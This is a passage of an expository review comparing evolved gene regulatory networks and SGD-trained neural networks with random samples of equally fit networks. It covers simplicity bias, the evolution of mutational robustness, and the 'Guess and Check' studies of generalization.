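Complex functions greatly outnumber simple ones. If K is the length in bits of a function's shortest description, the number of functions at each level of complexity grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that in ordinary networks the probability of any one function falls as about 2^-K. The two effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to have one level of complexity as another. This balance is sensitive to the strength of the preference for simple functions. If the probability fell as 2^-0.9K, functions that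 needed 100 more bits would be about a thousand times as likely in total.

Increasing the scale of the random weights weakened the bias toward simple functions in a ten-layer network whose units use the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. At a scale of 1, the network had the balance just described. At a scale of 8, almost every draw gave a complex function. Each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but by that estimate it would turn up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

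Mingard, Rees and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on half of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other half. For simple target functions, the networks with large-scale weights made many more mistakes. For very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training half did no better than chance. Changing the scale of the weights also changes where training starts, so comparing the two trained networks alone does not show how much of the difference comes from the functions that random weights tend to produce and how much comes from training.

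Drawing weights at random can become equivalent to drawing functions at random. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), a preprint of the same work, shows that this happens in infinitely wide tanh networks as the depth and the scale of the weights both grow without limit. The outputs for different inputs become unrelated, and every function becomes equally likely.

The preference also depends on the type of unit. Most of the networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled used ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the input of a ReLU unit at most doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the network's output without changing its overall pattern. In a tanh unit, larger weights turn a gentle slope into a near-step, and many layers of these can produce a very irregular function.

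In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many network designs by drawing random weights and measuring how finely the output varied across the input space. ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight scale they tried. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units became much more complex as depth or weight scale increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed every type of network towards simple functions, and multiplying internal signals together did the opposite. Layer normalization, which rescales internal signals to a standard size, removed the effect of the weight scale. The number of units per layer made no difference.

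Teney and colleagues also built a network that adds up waves of every frequency with random strengths, without favouring any frequency. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless, because it is no more likely to learn one function that fits the training data than another.

The bias toward simple functions is therefore a property of the popular neural network designs, not of neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues point out that researchers settled on those designs over the years because they performed well, so someone who samples random ReLU networks is sampling from an ensemble that engineers have already selected. The bias also helps only when the function to be learned is simple. Teney and colleagues report that designs biased toward more complex functions can do better on some tasks, such as arithmetic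 in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

### What can justify a measure

Giving every possibility equal probability does not by itself justify a choice of random sample, because a sample that is uniform under one description of a system is usually uneven under another. To predict what selection will produce, the best starting point is the process that supplies the candidates. Mutation changes the letters of an RNA sequence, which is why random sequences predicted natural molecules better than random shapes did.

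Neural networks have an even clearer source of variation, because a program draws their initial weights from a distribution that engineers specified, and researchers can sample from the same one. For ReLU networks, the details of this distribution hardly matter, since Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained almost the same frequencies from Gaussian and uniform weights with several spreads. For tanh networks, the results above show that the scale has to match the one used in training.

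Nobody has a comparable basis for choosing a measure over the logical rules of genes. Mutation neither picks a rule from a list of all rules nor fills in a checklist. Ghosh and Kadelka accept that drawing checklists would be reasonable if the checklist reflected the biological process, and they regard the two methods as different biological hypotheses. An even sample of rules does describe how the logic of cells compares with all possible logic of the same kind. To say what mutation would produce without selection, biologists would need to measure how often changes in regulatory DNA turn one rule into another.

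Another approach, used in Kauffman's refined ensembles, is to randomize only some features of a real network. *BoolForge* (2025) describes software that can preserve, for example, the number of links per gene or the layers of each rule while randomizing the rest. Any remaining difference between the real and randomized networks cannot be due to the preserved features alone. But this method can also hide selection. If evolution stabilized a network by reducing the number of regulators per gene, a random network with the same reduced number would share much of that stability, and selection would seem unnecessary to explain it.

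When there is no reason to prefer one measure, researchers can at least check whether a finding holds under others. The excess of insensitive rules in the 122 models becomes larger when rules are drawn evenly, so the older sampling method did not create it. The conclusion about the feedforward loop is less certain, because two ways of growing a network without selection led to opposite results.

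## Among gene networks that work equally well, does evolution pick at random?

Nobody knows which gene networks mutation would produce without selection, so a difference between real and random networks can reflect the selection criterion, the evolutionary search, or a wrong choice of distribution for the random sample. In a computer model, researchers can avoid this problem by evolving a population within a known set of networks, drawing a random sample from the same set, and comparing the two at equal fitness. Any remaining difference is due to the search.

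### A comparison at equal fitness

Kaneko and Kikuchi made this comparison with the networks of 32 genes and 80 links described earlier, whose fitness is the strength of their response to a signal. Each gene's activity lies between 0 and 1 and rises along an S-shaped curve as its regulators activate it more strongly. Only about one in 10^16 of these networks has a fitness of at least 0.99, but there are about 10^145 networks in total, so about 10^129 are that fit.

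Their sampler is the random walk described earlier, which changes one link at a time and visits all fitness levels about equally often. It always accepts a change to a rarer fitness level, but it accepts a change to a level a thousand times as common only one time in a thousand. All networks within a level are equally likely to appear. Kaneko and Kikuchi collected about 50,000 networks per level, which gave them a sample of the conditioned ensemble at every level.

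Their simulated evolution started with 1,000 random networks. In each generation they kept the 500 fittest and made one copy of each, replacing one random link in every copy. After 150 generations they took the fittest network and traced its ancestors. They did this 100,000 times and sorted the ancestors by fitness to compare them with the random sample at each fitness level.

To measure mutational robustness, they deleted each of a network's 80 links in turn and averaged the resulting fitness values. Evolved and randomly sampled networks were equally robust up to a fitness of about 0.5. Above that, the evolved networks were more robust, and the gap widened as fitness rose. A second simulation, which kept 900 networks per generation instead of 500, gave almost the same result.

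In the fittest networks, deleting a single link usually makes hardly any difference, but a few links are essential, and deleting any one of them destroys the response to the signal. Kaneko and Kikuchi counted a link as essential if fitness fell below 0.8 without it.

| Networks with a fitness of at least 0.99 | Random sample | Evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Most common number of essential links | 15 | 3 |
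| Share with no essential links | 0.4% | over 2% |
| Share with only one path from input to output | 4% | 0.1% |
| Most common number of genes with a path to the output | 28 | 28 |
| Number of feedforward loops and other small patterns | slightly above random networks | almost the same as in the random sample |

Evolution therefore favours networks with few essential links over others that are equally fit, although nothing in the simulation rewarded robustness directly. Extra paths from input to output explain only part of this bias, because evolved networks had fewer essential links than sampled ones with the same number of paths.

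The last row of the table bears on the dispute over feedforward loops. In this model, fit networks have more of one type of feedforward loop than random networks do. Evolved networks have no more of that type than other networks of the same fitness, so the excess comes entirely from the fitness criterion.

### Why a population becomes robust

Every copy in the simulation loses one of its 80 links. If 15 links are essential, the copy loses an essential one about 19 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent if three are. Over ten successive copies, the chance that a line of descent never loses an essential link is 13 percent with 15 essential links and 68 percent with three. If two networks respond equally well to the signal, the one with fewer essential links leaves more working descendants.

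In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen calculated where this process ends. They considered a set of equally fit genotypes, which biologists call a neutral network, surrounded by much less fit ones. Neighbours are again one mutation apart. If the genotypes are gene networks, each point in the neutral network is a whole gene network.

Suppose five fit genotypes form a star, in which the hub has four leaves as neighbours and the leaves are not neighbours of one another. Each genotype has ten possible mutations, so four of the hub's mutations are harmless and six are fatal, while each leaf has one harmless mutation and nine fatal ones. The average number of fit neighbours in a uniform sample of the five genotypes is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6.

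Now suppose a large population evolves on the star, with one individual in ten mutating in each generation. If there are 200 individuals at the hub and 100 at each leaf, 20 mutate at the hub, of which 12 die and two move to each leaf. At each leaf ten mutate, of which nine die and one moves to the hub. That leaves 200 − 20 + 4 = 184 at the hub and 100 − 10 + 2 = 92 at each leaf. The survivors then reproduce until the population regains its original size, and the hub again has twice as many individuals as each leaf. A third of the population is at the hub, so the average number of fit neighbours is 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2.

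The general rule is an equation for the share P(s) of the population at each genotype s:

λP(s) = sum of P(t) over all fit neighbours t of s

For the star, if h is the share at the hub and l the share at each leaf, the equation gives λh = 4l and λl = h. Hence λ² = 4, so λ = 2 and h = 2l, as in the example. In general, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. Van Nimwegen and colleagues proved that λ equals the average number of fit neighbours per member of a large population. The mutation rate cancels out, so this average depends only on the shape of the neutral network.

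The result requires a population varied enough for robust and fragile genotypes to compete. Let M be the number of individuals and μ the probability that each one mutates per generation. If Mμ is much smaller than 1, the individuals are nearly always identical. A mutant usually dies out but occasionally replaces all the others, so the whole population moves around the star like a single walker. The walker tries a random mutation and stays where it is if that mutation is fatal. It spends equal time at each genotype, which brings the average back to 1.6.

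Van Nimwegen and colleagues call this walker a blind ant. They compare it with a myopic ant, which can tell which neighbours are fit and steps only to those. The myopic ant spends half its time at the hub.

| Search | Share at the hub | Average number of fit neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Blind ant, or a population with Mμ far below 1 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Population with Mμ far above 1 | 33% | 2 |
| Myopic ant | 50% | 2.5 |

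Only the blind ant reproduces the conditioned ensemble. The exponential formula for selection could ignore how the population searches because it assumes that mutations are rare, in which case a population samples equally fit genotypes evenly.

To test the theory, van Nimwegen and colleagues used 51,028 RNA sequences of 18 bases that fold into the same shape and form a single neutral network. Each sequence has 54 possible single-letter mutants, of which 12.0 keep the shape on average. The theory predicts that this average will rise in an evolving population to the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, about 15.7. Simulated populations of 10,000 molecules settled at that value whether they started from a sequence with five fit neighbours or one with 24. In other runs, the population average stayed near 12.0 when Mμ, the population size times the mutation rate, was below 1,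 and levelled off at 15.7 when Mμ was above about 500.

This seems to conflict with the finding that natural RNA is about as robust as random sequences. A possible explanation is that a short molecule mutates so rarely that Mμ is small even in a large population, but Dingle and colleagues did not design their comparison to test this. Their comparison covered many shapes at once, so differences between shapes could also have hidden a gain in robustness within each shape.

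### From RNA to gene networks

In *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007) applied the theory to gene networks that either work or fail. A network works if it goes from a given starting pattern of gene activity to a given final pattern and stays there. With 20 genes, about five in a billion random networks work.

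The working networks differ greatly in robustness. In one sample of 10,000, the most robust network still worked after 98 percent of single-link changes, and the least robust after 0.3 percent. A large population under selection was more robust on average than a uniform sample of working networks. The difference grew with the number of genes, and at 40 genes the population was about three times as robust.

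A population can become more robust in this way only if it can get from fragile networks to robust ones without passing through networks that fail. Ciliberti and colleagues listed all 37,338 working networks of a certain type with five genes. A random walk through working networks, changing one link at a time, reached every one of them. Among larger networks, nearly all the working ones they sampled also belonged to one connected set. *The ensemble of gene regulatory networks at mutation–selection balance* (Yang and Scarpino, 2023) proves that in a simpler model, where each gene has one activator and one product, the working networks are always connected. It also proves that a network's frequency in an infinitely large population follows the same eigenvalue equation if mutations are rare and all working networks are equally fit.

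In Kaneko and Kikuchi's main simulation, fitness was still rising, so the robustness of the evolved networks might have been a temporary result of that rise. To test this, they ran further simulations in which any fitness above 0.99 counted as 0.99. When all the surviving networks first reached that limit, the number of essential links still varied widely within and between runs. Robustness then continued to increase, even though selection among the survivors could no longer favour higher fitness. The numbers stopped changing after about 2,000 generations, with two essential links most common in some runs and four in others, so the robustness was not temporary.

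But four of the six long runs ended with one distribution of essential links and two ended with another, which suggests that the fittest networks in this model form a few separate groups. A population that enters one group may never reach another, even over a million generations. The eigenvalue equation describes how a population spreads out within a connected group, but which group a population enters depends on its history.

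History also matters when there are several fitness peaks. Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023), in *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, used the same kind of sampler on genetic codes, the tables cells use to translate DNA into proteins. They estimated that about one random code in 10^20 limits the harm from errors as well as the standard code does. The best codes formed four peaks, and the share of codes on each peak differed between simulated evolution and the random sample.

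### When equally fit networks behave differently

Evolution can also affect what a network does, as long as networks that behave differently can be equally fit. In Kaneko and Kikuchi's simulations, evolved networks were less often bistable (able to settle into either of two states under the same signal) than randomly sampled networks of the same fitness. This is probably because many bistable networks are fragile, while nearly all networks with a single stable state are about as robust as their fitness allows. But all the fittest networks are bistable, so evolution can only delay bistability.

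Nagata and Kikuchi (2020), in *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks*, had already found that all the fittest networks were bistable in a model with different wiring rules. In that model, two genes could not regulate each other and no gene could regulate itself, which ruled out the simplest ways of building a bistable switch. Since two different sets of networks gave the same result, bistability seems to follow from the requirement for a strong response.

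Maruyama and Kikuchi (2026), in *Funnel-like protein energy landscapes emerge from functional evolution under thermal fluctuations*, give a similar example, modeling proteins as chains of 20 units on a flat grid. They defined fitness as the probability that a chain displays a small active site while heat keeps changing its shape. This definition doesn't refer to the chain's overall structure, yet at a moderate temperature, 500 of the fittest sequence patterns had only four different most stable structures between them. At a very low temperature, 200 fit sequences had 187. A search for fit sequences can therefore end at far fewer structures at the moderate temperature than at the low one. They simulated evolution only at the moderate temperature, where two of 40 runs reached the fittest sequence that the sampler had found.

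Kikuchi (2024), in *Phenotype selection due to mutational robustness*, studied a case in which several behaviours remain possible at high fitness. The networks have 40 genes and 120 links. Each network first settles with the signal off, and then the signal comes on. Fitness is the resulting rise in the output, so it does not depend on what happens if the signal goes off again. Kikuchi raised the signal gradually from zero to its maximum and lowered it again, and found three kinds of response:

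- In a monostable network, the output follows the same path down as it took up.
- In a toggle switch, the output also returns to its starting level, but it takes a different path on the way down because the network is bistable over part of the range.
- In a one-way switch, the output stays high even after the signal has returned to zero. Cells use such switches for irreversible changes, such as the maturation of a frog's egg.

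In the random sample, most networks of low fitness are monostable. Toggle switches become more common as fitness rises, and one-way switches dominate at the highest levels. One-way switches were much rarer in the simulations than in the random sample at the same fitness, so someone using the conditioned ensemble to predict what evolution produces would overestimate how common they are at high fitness. The bound ε/p doesn't rule out this kind of error, because it limits only the effect of the criterion.

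Kikuchi checked that this was not a temporary effect by running a second kind of simulation, in which chance partly determined which networks survived. Average fitness soon stopped rising, and Kikuchi followed five populations for a million generations each. One-way switches were even rarer than in the first simulation across the fitness levels compared, 0.85 to 0.94.

One-way switches are rare because many of them are fragile. Kikuchi counted a link as essential if removing it lowered fitness below 0.5. At a fitness of about 0.9, monostable networks in the random sample had the fewest essential links and one-way switches had the most. In one of these switches, 109 of the 120 links were essential. The one-way switches left in the second simulation all had few essential links.

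These robust one-way switches also had a different structure. Kikuchi found 42 with no essential links. In 39 of them, the input and output genes each activated itself and the other, and the remaining three had all but one of these four links. None of 20 very fragile one-way switches from the random sample had this core, and these fragile switches seemed to depend on many genes acting together. Kikuchi compared the two extremes, so the result does not show how common the core is among all evolved one-way switches. It does show that the search can affect small wiring patterns within one type of behaviour, even though Kaneko and Kikuchi found almost no effect on such patterns in fit networks as a whole.

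### Properties that hardly change

If evolution makes networks robust to mutation, we might expect it to make them less chaotic too. Sevim and Rikvold (2007), in *Chaotic Gene Regulatory Networks Can Be Robust Against Mutations and Noise*, tested this on networks of ten genes, each either on or off. They drew random networks and kept those that settled into a steady pattern within 30 steps of a random starting state. They made 500 copies of each and let them evolve for 400 generations, selecting networks that still reached the original's final pattern. The starting networks are a sample of the conditioned ensemble, so this is another test of the effect of the search.

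In networks with an average of ten inputs per gene, evolution raised the share of mutations that left the final pattern intact from 63 to 92 percent. The number of steps needed to reach the pattern fell to about two, however many links the networks had. But the networks' average sensitivity fell only slightly, and the sizes of the attractors' basins hardly changed. A shorter preliminary study, Sevim and Rikvold's *Are Genetically Robust Regulatory Networks Dynamically Different from Random Ones?*, also found that evolution made the networks only slightly more ordered.

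These results are compatible with those of Kaneko and Kikuchi, because selection acted on only a small part of each network's behavior. A network of ten genes has 1,024 states, but a path of two steps passes through only three of them. Selection can make that path short and robust to flips without much effect on the other states. Consistent with this, single flips became less likely to send highly connected networks to a different attractor, and this improvement was larger along the path than over all states.

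The most robust evolved networks had the most links and were also the most chaotic. Sevim and Rikvold conclude that networks can evolve robustness without being at the edge of chaos. Their result also shows that robustness can change greatly while sensitivity barely changes, so typical sensitivity is weak evidence that selection has not shaped a network.

Even selection for stability can leave a network looking chaotic. Szejka and Drossel, in *Evolution of Canalizing Boolean Networks*, defined fitness as the percentage of single-gene flips after which a network returns to its attractor. They mutated one network of 20 to 100 genes at a time and accepted every change that did not lower its fitness. Every network reached 100 percent within 40 accepted mutations. In each evolved network, at least 90 percent of starting states led to the same attractor. But the genes were as sensitive to their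 inputs as before, their rules were no more canalizing, and about half the genes kept switching on and off, as in chaotic networks.

Szejka and Drossel's result is mainly evidence about the selection criterion. They mutated a single network at random and left it unchanged when a mutation failed, much like the blind ant, so their method could not show a population gathering around robust genotypes. Mihaljev and Drossel later evolved whole populations, again selecting for stability after a flip (*Evolution of a population of random Boolean networks*, 2008). Populations with higher mutation rates became more robust to mutation, as the theory predicts. The populations reached high fitness quickly, while the number of links per gene rose very slowly.

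Bornholdt and Sneppen's earlier study, *Robustness as an Evolutionary Principle*, did find a large change in dynamics. They repeatedly mutated a network and kept the new version only if it behaved exactly like the old one from a random starting state. The evolved networks had much shorter cycles than random networks with the same number of links, and typically about half of their genes stayed permanently on or off. This standard tests a new starting state at every step, so over time it covers much more of a network's behaviour than Sevim and Rikvold's single path does, which may be why the dynamics changed more. But Bornholdt and Sneppen compared the evolved networks with all random networks, not just those that meet a standard, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the standard from the effect of the evolutionary search.

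### How strong the effect is likely to be in nature

The advantage of robustness cannot exceed the mutation rate. Suppose that an individual mutates with probability μ and that a fraction r of mutations are harmless. The share of offspring that still work is then

1 − μ(1 − r)

Raising r from 0.7 to 0.9 increases this share by 0.2μ. If μ is one in 10,000, the gain is 0.002 percentage points, and even perfect robustness would add at most 0.01 points to the share that works. A fragile network would usually outcompete a robust one if its direct fitness advantage were larger than that.

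The simulations favour robustness far more than natural conditions do. Kaneko and Kikuchi mutated half the population in every generation, and Kikuchi did the same. Real networks mutate much less often, although the relevant rate is for the whole network, so it increases with network size. Kikuchi accepts that selection for robustness is weak, and that its effect on which phenotypes evolve may be weaker still. This selection should matter most when a large population stays near the same fitness for a long time, because small differences can then accumulate.

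The best experimental evidence comes from proteins. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applied the eigenvalue result to laboratory evolution experiments. It estimates that in a large population, an average of about 51 percent of single-letter changes to the gene would leave the protein working. This is more than the average for all working sequences in the neutral network. The calculation assumes that all mutations are equally likely, but in the experiments they were not.

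Kikuchi suggests looking for the effect in bacteria under constant stress, such as exposure to an antibiotic, where different phenotypes may have similar fitness. Kikuchi also says that genetic engineers might be able to build phenotypes that evolution rarely reaches. If they built a fragile one-way switch and a robust one that worked equally well, they could test whether the robust one takes over in a large population and whether its advantage disappears in a small one.

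## Do trained neural networks generalize like random networks that fit the same data?

A neural network generalizes if it gives correct outputs for inputs it was not trained on. A large network can usually fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, most of which do no better than guessing on new inputs, yet networks trained with SGD tend to generalize well. SGD may steer towards solutions that generalize. Alternatively, such solutions may take up most of the weight settings that fit the data, so almost any search would end at one. To decide between these explanations, researchers have compared trained networks with random networks that fit the same data, as biologists did with simulated gene networks, but the neural network studies have produced conflicting results.

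### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared trained networks with random networks that fit the same data, one function at a time. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then tested it on 100 other images and treated its 100 answers as the function it had learned. A network this large could in principle fit the training data and give any of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets of answers.

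To estimate how often SGD finds each function, they trained the network a million times from fresh random weights. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and counted how often each set of answers came up.

The posterior, the probability of each function among random networks that fit the data, was harder to estimate. Sampling random weights until a network classified 10,000 images correctly would take too long, so the researchers used a mathematical result about infinitely wide networks. If such a network has random weights, its outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and standard formulas give the distribution of the unknown outputs once some are known. The researchers set the outputs for the training images close to +1 or −1, drew a million sets of outputs for the 100 test images, and kept only the signs.

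The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both. For these functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only 10^-30. On average, SGD misclassified 1.88 percent of the test images and the random networks misclassified 1.61 percent. Only about one in 10^25 of the possible sets of answers has three errors or fewer, so both methods strongly favour the same tiny group of accurate functions. Experiments with pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere also showed a clear correlation between the two probabilities.

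Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement the same way as the arrival of the frequent in RNA. If one function takes up vastly more weight space than another, more starting points probably lead to it. They also stopped training at the first perfect fit, much as evolution may keep the first RNA shape that works.

If this explanation is right, the agreement should weaken when functions differ less in volume. To test this, the researchers gave 20 percent of the training images random labels, which no simple function can fit. Trained networks then misclassified 13.4 percent of test images, compared with 5.8 percent for random networks that fit the same data. The functions found by both methods held 99.3 percent of the posterior probability but accounted for only 24.3 percent of the training runs. Training still found the common functions, but it also found many that are very rare among random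 networks.

The search had some effect even with correct labels. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the error rose from 1.13 to 2.67 percent when the batch size increased from 32 to 512 images. The posterior does not depend on batch size, so the search must have caused the difference. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. That is fair if the question is why networks misclassify about 2 percent of images rather than 50, but an engineer would care about an error rate that more than doubles.

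The Gaussian formula is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. In addition, the method requires outputs close to +1 or −1, which is stricter than requiring only the right sign, which is enough to classify an image correctly. Mingard and colleagues required only the right sign in some experiments, with a further approximation. The probabilities still rose and fell together but matched less closely, possibly because of the approximation. They also cite an earlier study that sampled networks of finite width and found larger differences from trained ones.

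### Guess and Check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, avoided these approximations by drawing random networks. Their procedure, Guess and Check, draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, tests the network on the training data, and starts again if the network makes any mistake. It uses the training data only to accept or reject a finished network, so it samples the conditioned ensemble directly.

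Chiang and colleagues gave LeNet, a small image-recognition network with more than 10,000 weights, between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. The network was large enough to fit these images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, yet Guess and Check reached a test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that weights that generalize well occupy most of the volume of all weights that fit the training data.

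The training sets had to be very small because random networks rarely fit larger ones. If a random network's answers were coin flips, it would classify 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets with other methods that use no gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping improvements. Networks trained this way generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, but these methods also search step by step, so the result is not direct evidence about volume.

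Chiang and colleagues' comparison with SGD depended on grouping networks by loss. Training loss continues to fall after the last error disappears, as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights by ten can lower the loss without changing any answer. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights before calculating the loss, and compared random and trained networks with similar losses. In slides for a talk, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most networks that Guess and Check finds have higher losses.

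Grouping networks by loss means that a random network must match SGD's low loss, as well as fit the data, to be compared with it. This is a reasonable way to test whether SGD generalizes better than random networks that fit the data equally confidently. But the volume hypothesis concerns all the weights that fit the data, and most of these have higher loss than the weights SGD finds.

### A correction for initialization

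Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. These produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny almost as soon as the answers are correct. The gradients then become tiny too, and training practically stops.

Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 percent, compared with 82.8 percent for Guess and Check. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guess and Check did not improve, because the scale of the weights in a ReLU network does not affect its classifications.

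We can divide this improvement into the effects of the criterion and the search. An untrained random network is right exactly half the time on average, because swapping its two outputs gives an equally likely network with the opposite answers. The criterion, a perfect fit to 16 images, raises the average from 50 to 82.8 percent, and searching with SGD raises it further to 96.3 percent. The criterion accounts for more of the gain, but Guess and Check still makes more than four times as many errors as SGD.

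Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved nearly all of them on the test images. The resulting networks were no better or worse than those SGD produced from ordinary starting weights.

They then varied network size across three designs and two image datasets. Wider networks, with more units per layer, generalized better after SGD training. Under Guess and Check, width made almost no difference to accuracy or to the chance that a random network would fit the data, so the benefit of width comes from SGD's search. Extra depth consistently lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check, and SGD either got worse too or stayed about the same. They attribute the harm from depth to the networks themselves, and expect depth to help both methods when there is enough data.

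Chiang and colleagues reported that width improves Guess and Check when the loss is equal. Peleg and Hein show that this result depends on how one rescales the loss. Chiang and colleagues divided each output by a measure of the size of the weights, which changes with width for reasons unrelated to how well the network separates the two classes. Peleg and Hein instead divided it by an estimate of how steeply the output changes as the image changes, so their loss indicates an image's margin, which is how much the image would have to change to flip the network's answer. When they compared networks with similar values of this loss, wider random networks did worse.

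SGD finds networks with much larger margins than Guess and Check does. This probably explains much of SGD's advantage, but it doesn't explain all of it. When Peleg and Hein stopped SGD after one pass through the data, the trained networks had about the same range of losses as the random ones but were still more accurate at equal loss.

### Why random networks that fit can generalize

These experiments used so little data that the volume hypothesis might have seemed false even if it were true. There is a mathematical reason to expect Guess and Check to work with more data, if the function to be learned is common enough among random networks.

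Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target function, the one that gives every correct answer. Such a network fits any training set, so the share of random networks that fit is always at least p. Call a network bad if its error rate on new inputs is at least ε. It classifies N independent training examples correctly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). Dividing the frequency of bad networks that pass by the frequency of passing, as in the earlier bound on exceptions, gives

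average P(bad | fits) ≤ e^(−εN) / p

where the average is over possible training sets. Each new example shrinks the numerator, but the denominator stays fixed. With enough examples, nearly all the networks that fit must be good.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove a similar result by counting guesses. On average it takes 1/p guesses to draw a network that computes the target function, and Guess and Check stops no later than that. It is therefore choosing among roughly 1/p candidates, all drawn without reference to the data. They show that the chosen network has an error rate below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

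N > [−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

For an error rate below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, about 250 examples are enough if p is one in a million, and about 800 if p is 10^-30. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so even a very rare target can be learned from relatively few examples. But the number of guesses is proportional to 1/p, which makes the procedure infeasible for such a target.

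Buzaglo and colleagues then show that p is relatively large if a much narrower network could compute the target. For example, a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 1,201 weights, counting the constant terms. Suppose each weight has four possible values, including zero, and three hidden units are enough to compute the target. The large network computes the target if three of its units copy the small network and the other 97 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 134 weights, and the other 1,067 can take any value. About one random network in 10^81 meets these conditions, and the formula gives about 2,000 examples. A standard bound that counts all 1,201 weights would require about 17,000.

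The same calculation suggests that the bound could account for an error rate of 25 percent for ResNet50, an image recognition network trained on the large ImageNet collection, if a version with about 5 percent of the width could give all the correct answers. Nobody knows whether such a network exists.

The theory does not conflict with Peleg and Hein's experiments. With 16 examples and ε = 0.1, e^(−εN) is about 0.2, so the bound gives no information unless at least a fifth of all random networks compute the target exactly. The theory also does not show that SGD generalizes. Even when bad networks are a tiny share of those that fit the data, training could still end at one, and Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when practical training methods end at such networks.

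### A case where width ruins Guess and Check

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, in which the network is a product of weight matrices and has to reproduce a target matrix from partial information about it. They proved that Guess and Check generalizes worse as the matrices become wider, eventually doing no better than chance, but improves as the number of matrices grows. They describe the width result as the first standard case in which Guess and Check is provably inferior to gradient descent.

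A two-by-two matrix shows how increasing a random network's width makes it generalize worse. Suppose the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row is 3 followed by an unknown number. With a width of one, the network multiplies a column of two weights by a row of two weights, so the bottom row must be a multiple of the top row and the missing number must be 6. With a width of k, each entry is a sum of k random products. As k grows, with suitable scaling, the four entries become independent Gaussian numbers, so the three known entries no longer help predict the fourth.

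Depth has the opposite effect because a product of many random matrices tends to have rows that are nearly multiples of one another. If the target has this structure too, the known entries again predict the missing one.

The result for width may not carry over to image recognition. In an infinitely wide random network of the usual kind, similar images still get similar outputs, which is why Mingard and colleagues could use one to predict test answers. The entries of a matrix have no such similarity. The proof still shows that the volume hypothesis cannot hold for every network design. The benefit of depth found here may be specific to the task, since depth made Guess and Check worse in the image experiments.

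### Measuring volume without guessing

To study larger training sets, researchers have borrowed methods from physics that estimate volumes too small to find by guessing. They call the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy the entropy. An early example, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022), studied small networks trained to classify points arranged in spirals. Typical networks with no training errors had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

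Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied a related method to four kinds of task. They treated the weights like moving particles and the loss like energy, and compared typical networks with SGD-trained ones at the same training loss. The typical networks usually generalized at least as well as the trained ones, which Yang and colleagues call the high-entropy advantage. The advantage shrank as the networks became wider, and in one task it disappeared at a width of 1,000 units.

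Sampling weights uniformly requires limiting their range, because no uniform distribution exists over an infinite space. This limit affects what "typical" means, because a network with bounded weights can reach a low loss only by giving confident answers to the training examples. Requiring a low loss is therefore stricter than requiring no errors.

Typical networks can have an especially large advantage on tasks that show grokking, in which a trained network fits its training data long before it generalizes. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this delay to cooling a liquid so quickly that it turns to glass. By this account, gradient training reduces the loss too fast and traps the network among solutions that do not generalize. A training method that used estimates of entropy eliminated the delay.

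Even when both kinds of network generalize perfectly, they can differ in robustness. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports a test in which networks that had learned wrap-around arithmetic then had to memorize some new, noisy data. Networks drawn from the typical ones kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, another variant of SGD, fell to about 75 percent. Training therefore produced networks that were less robust than most others with the same accuracy, whereas the search in the gene-network simulations produced more robust ones.

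### Is the amount of data the answer?

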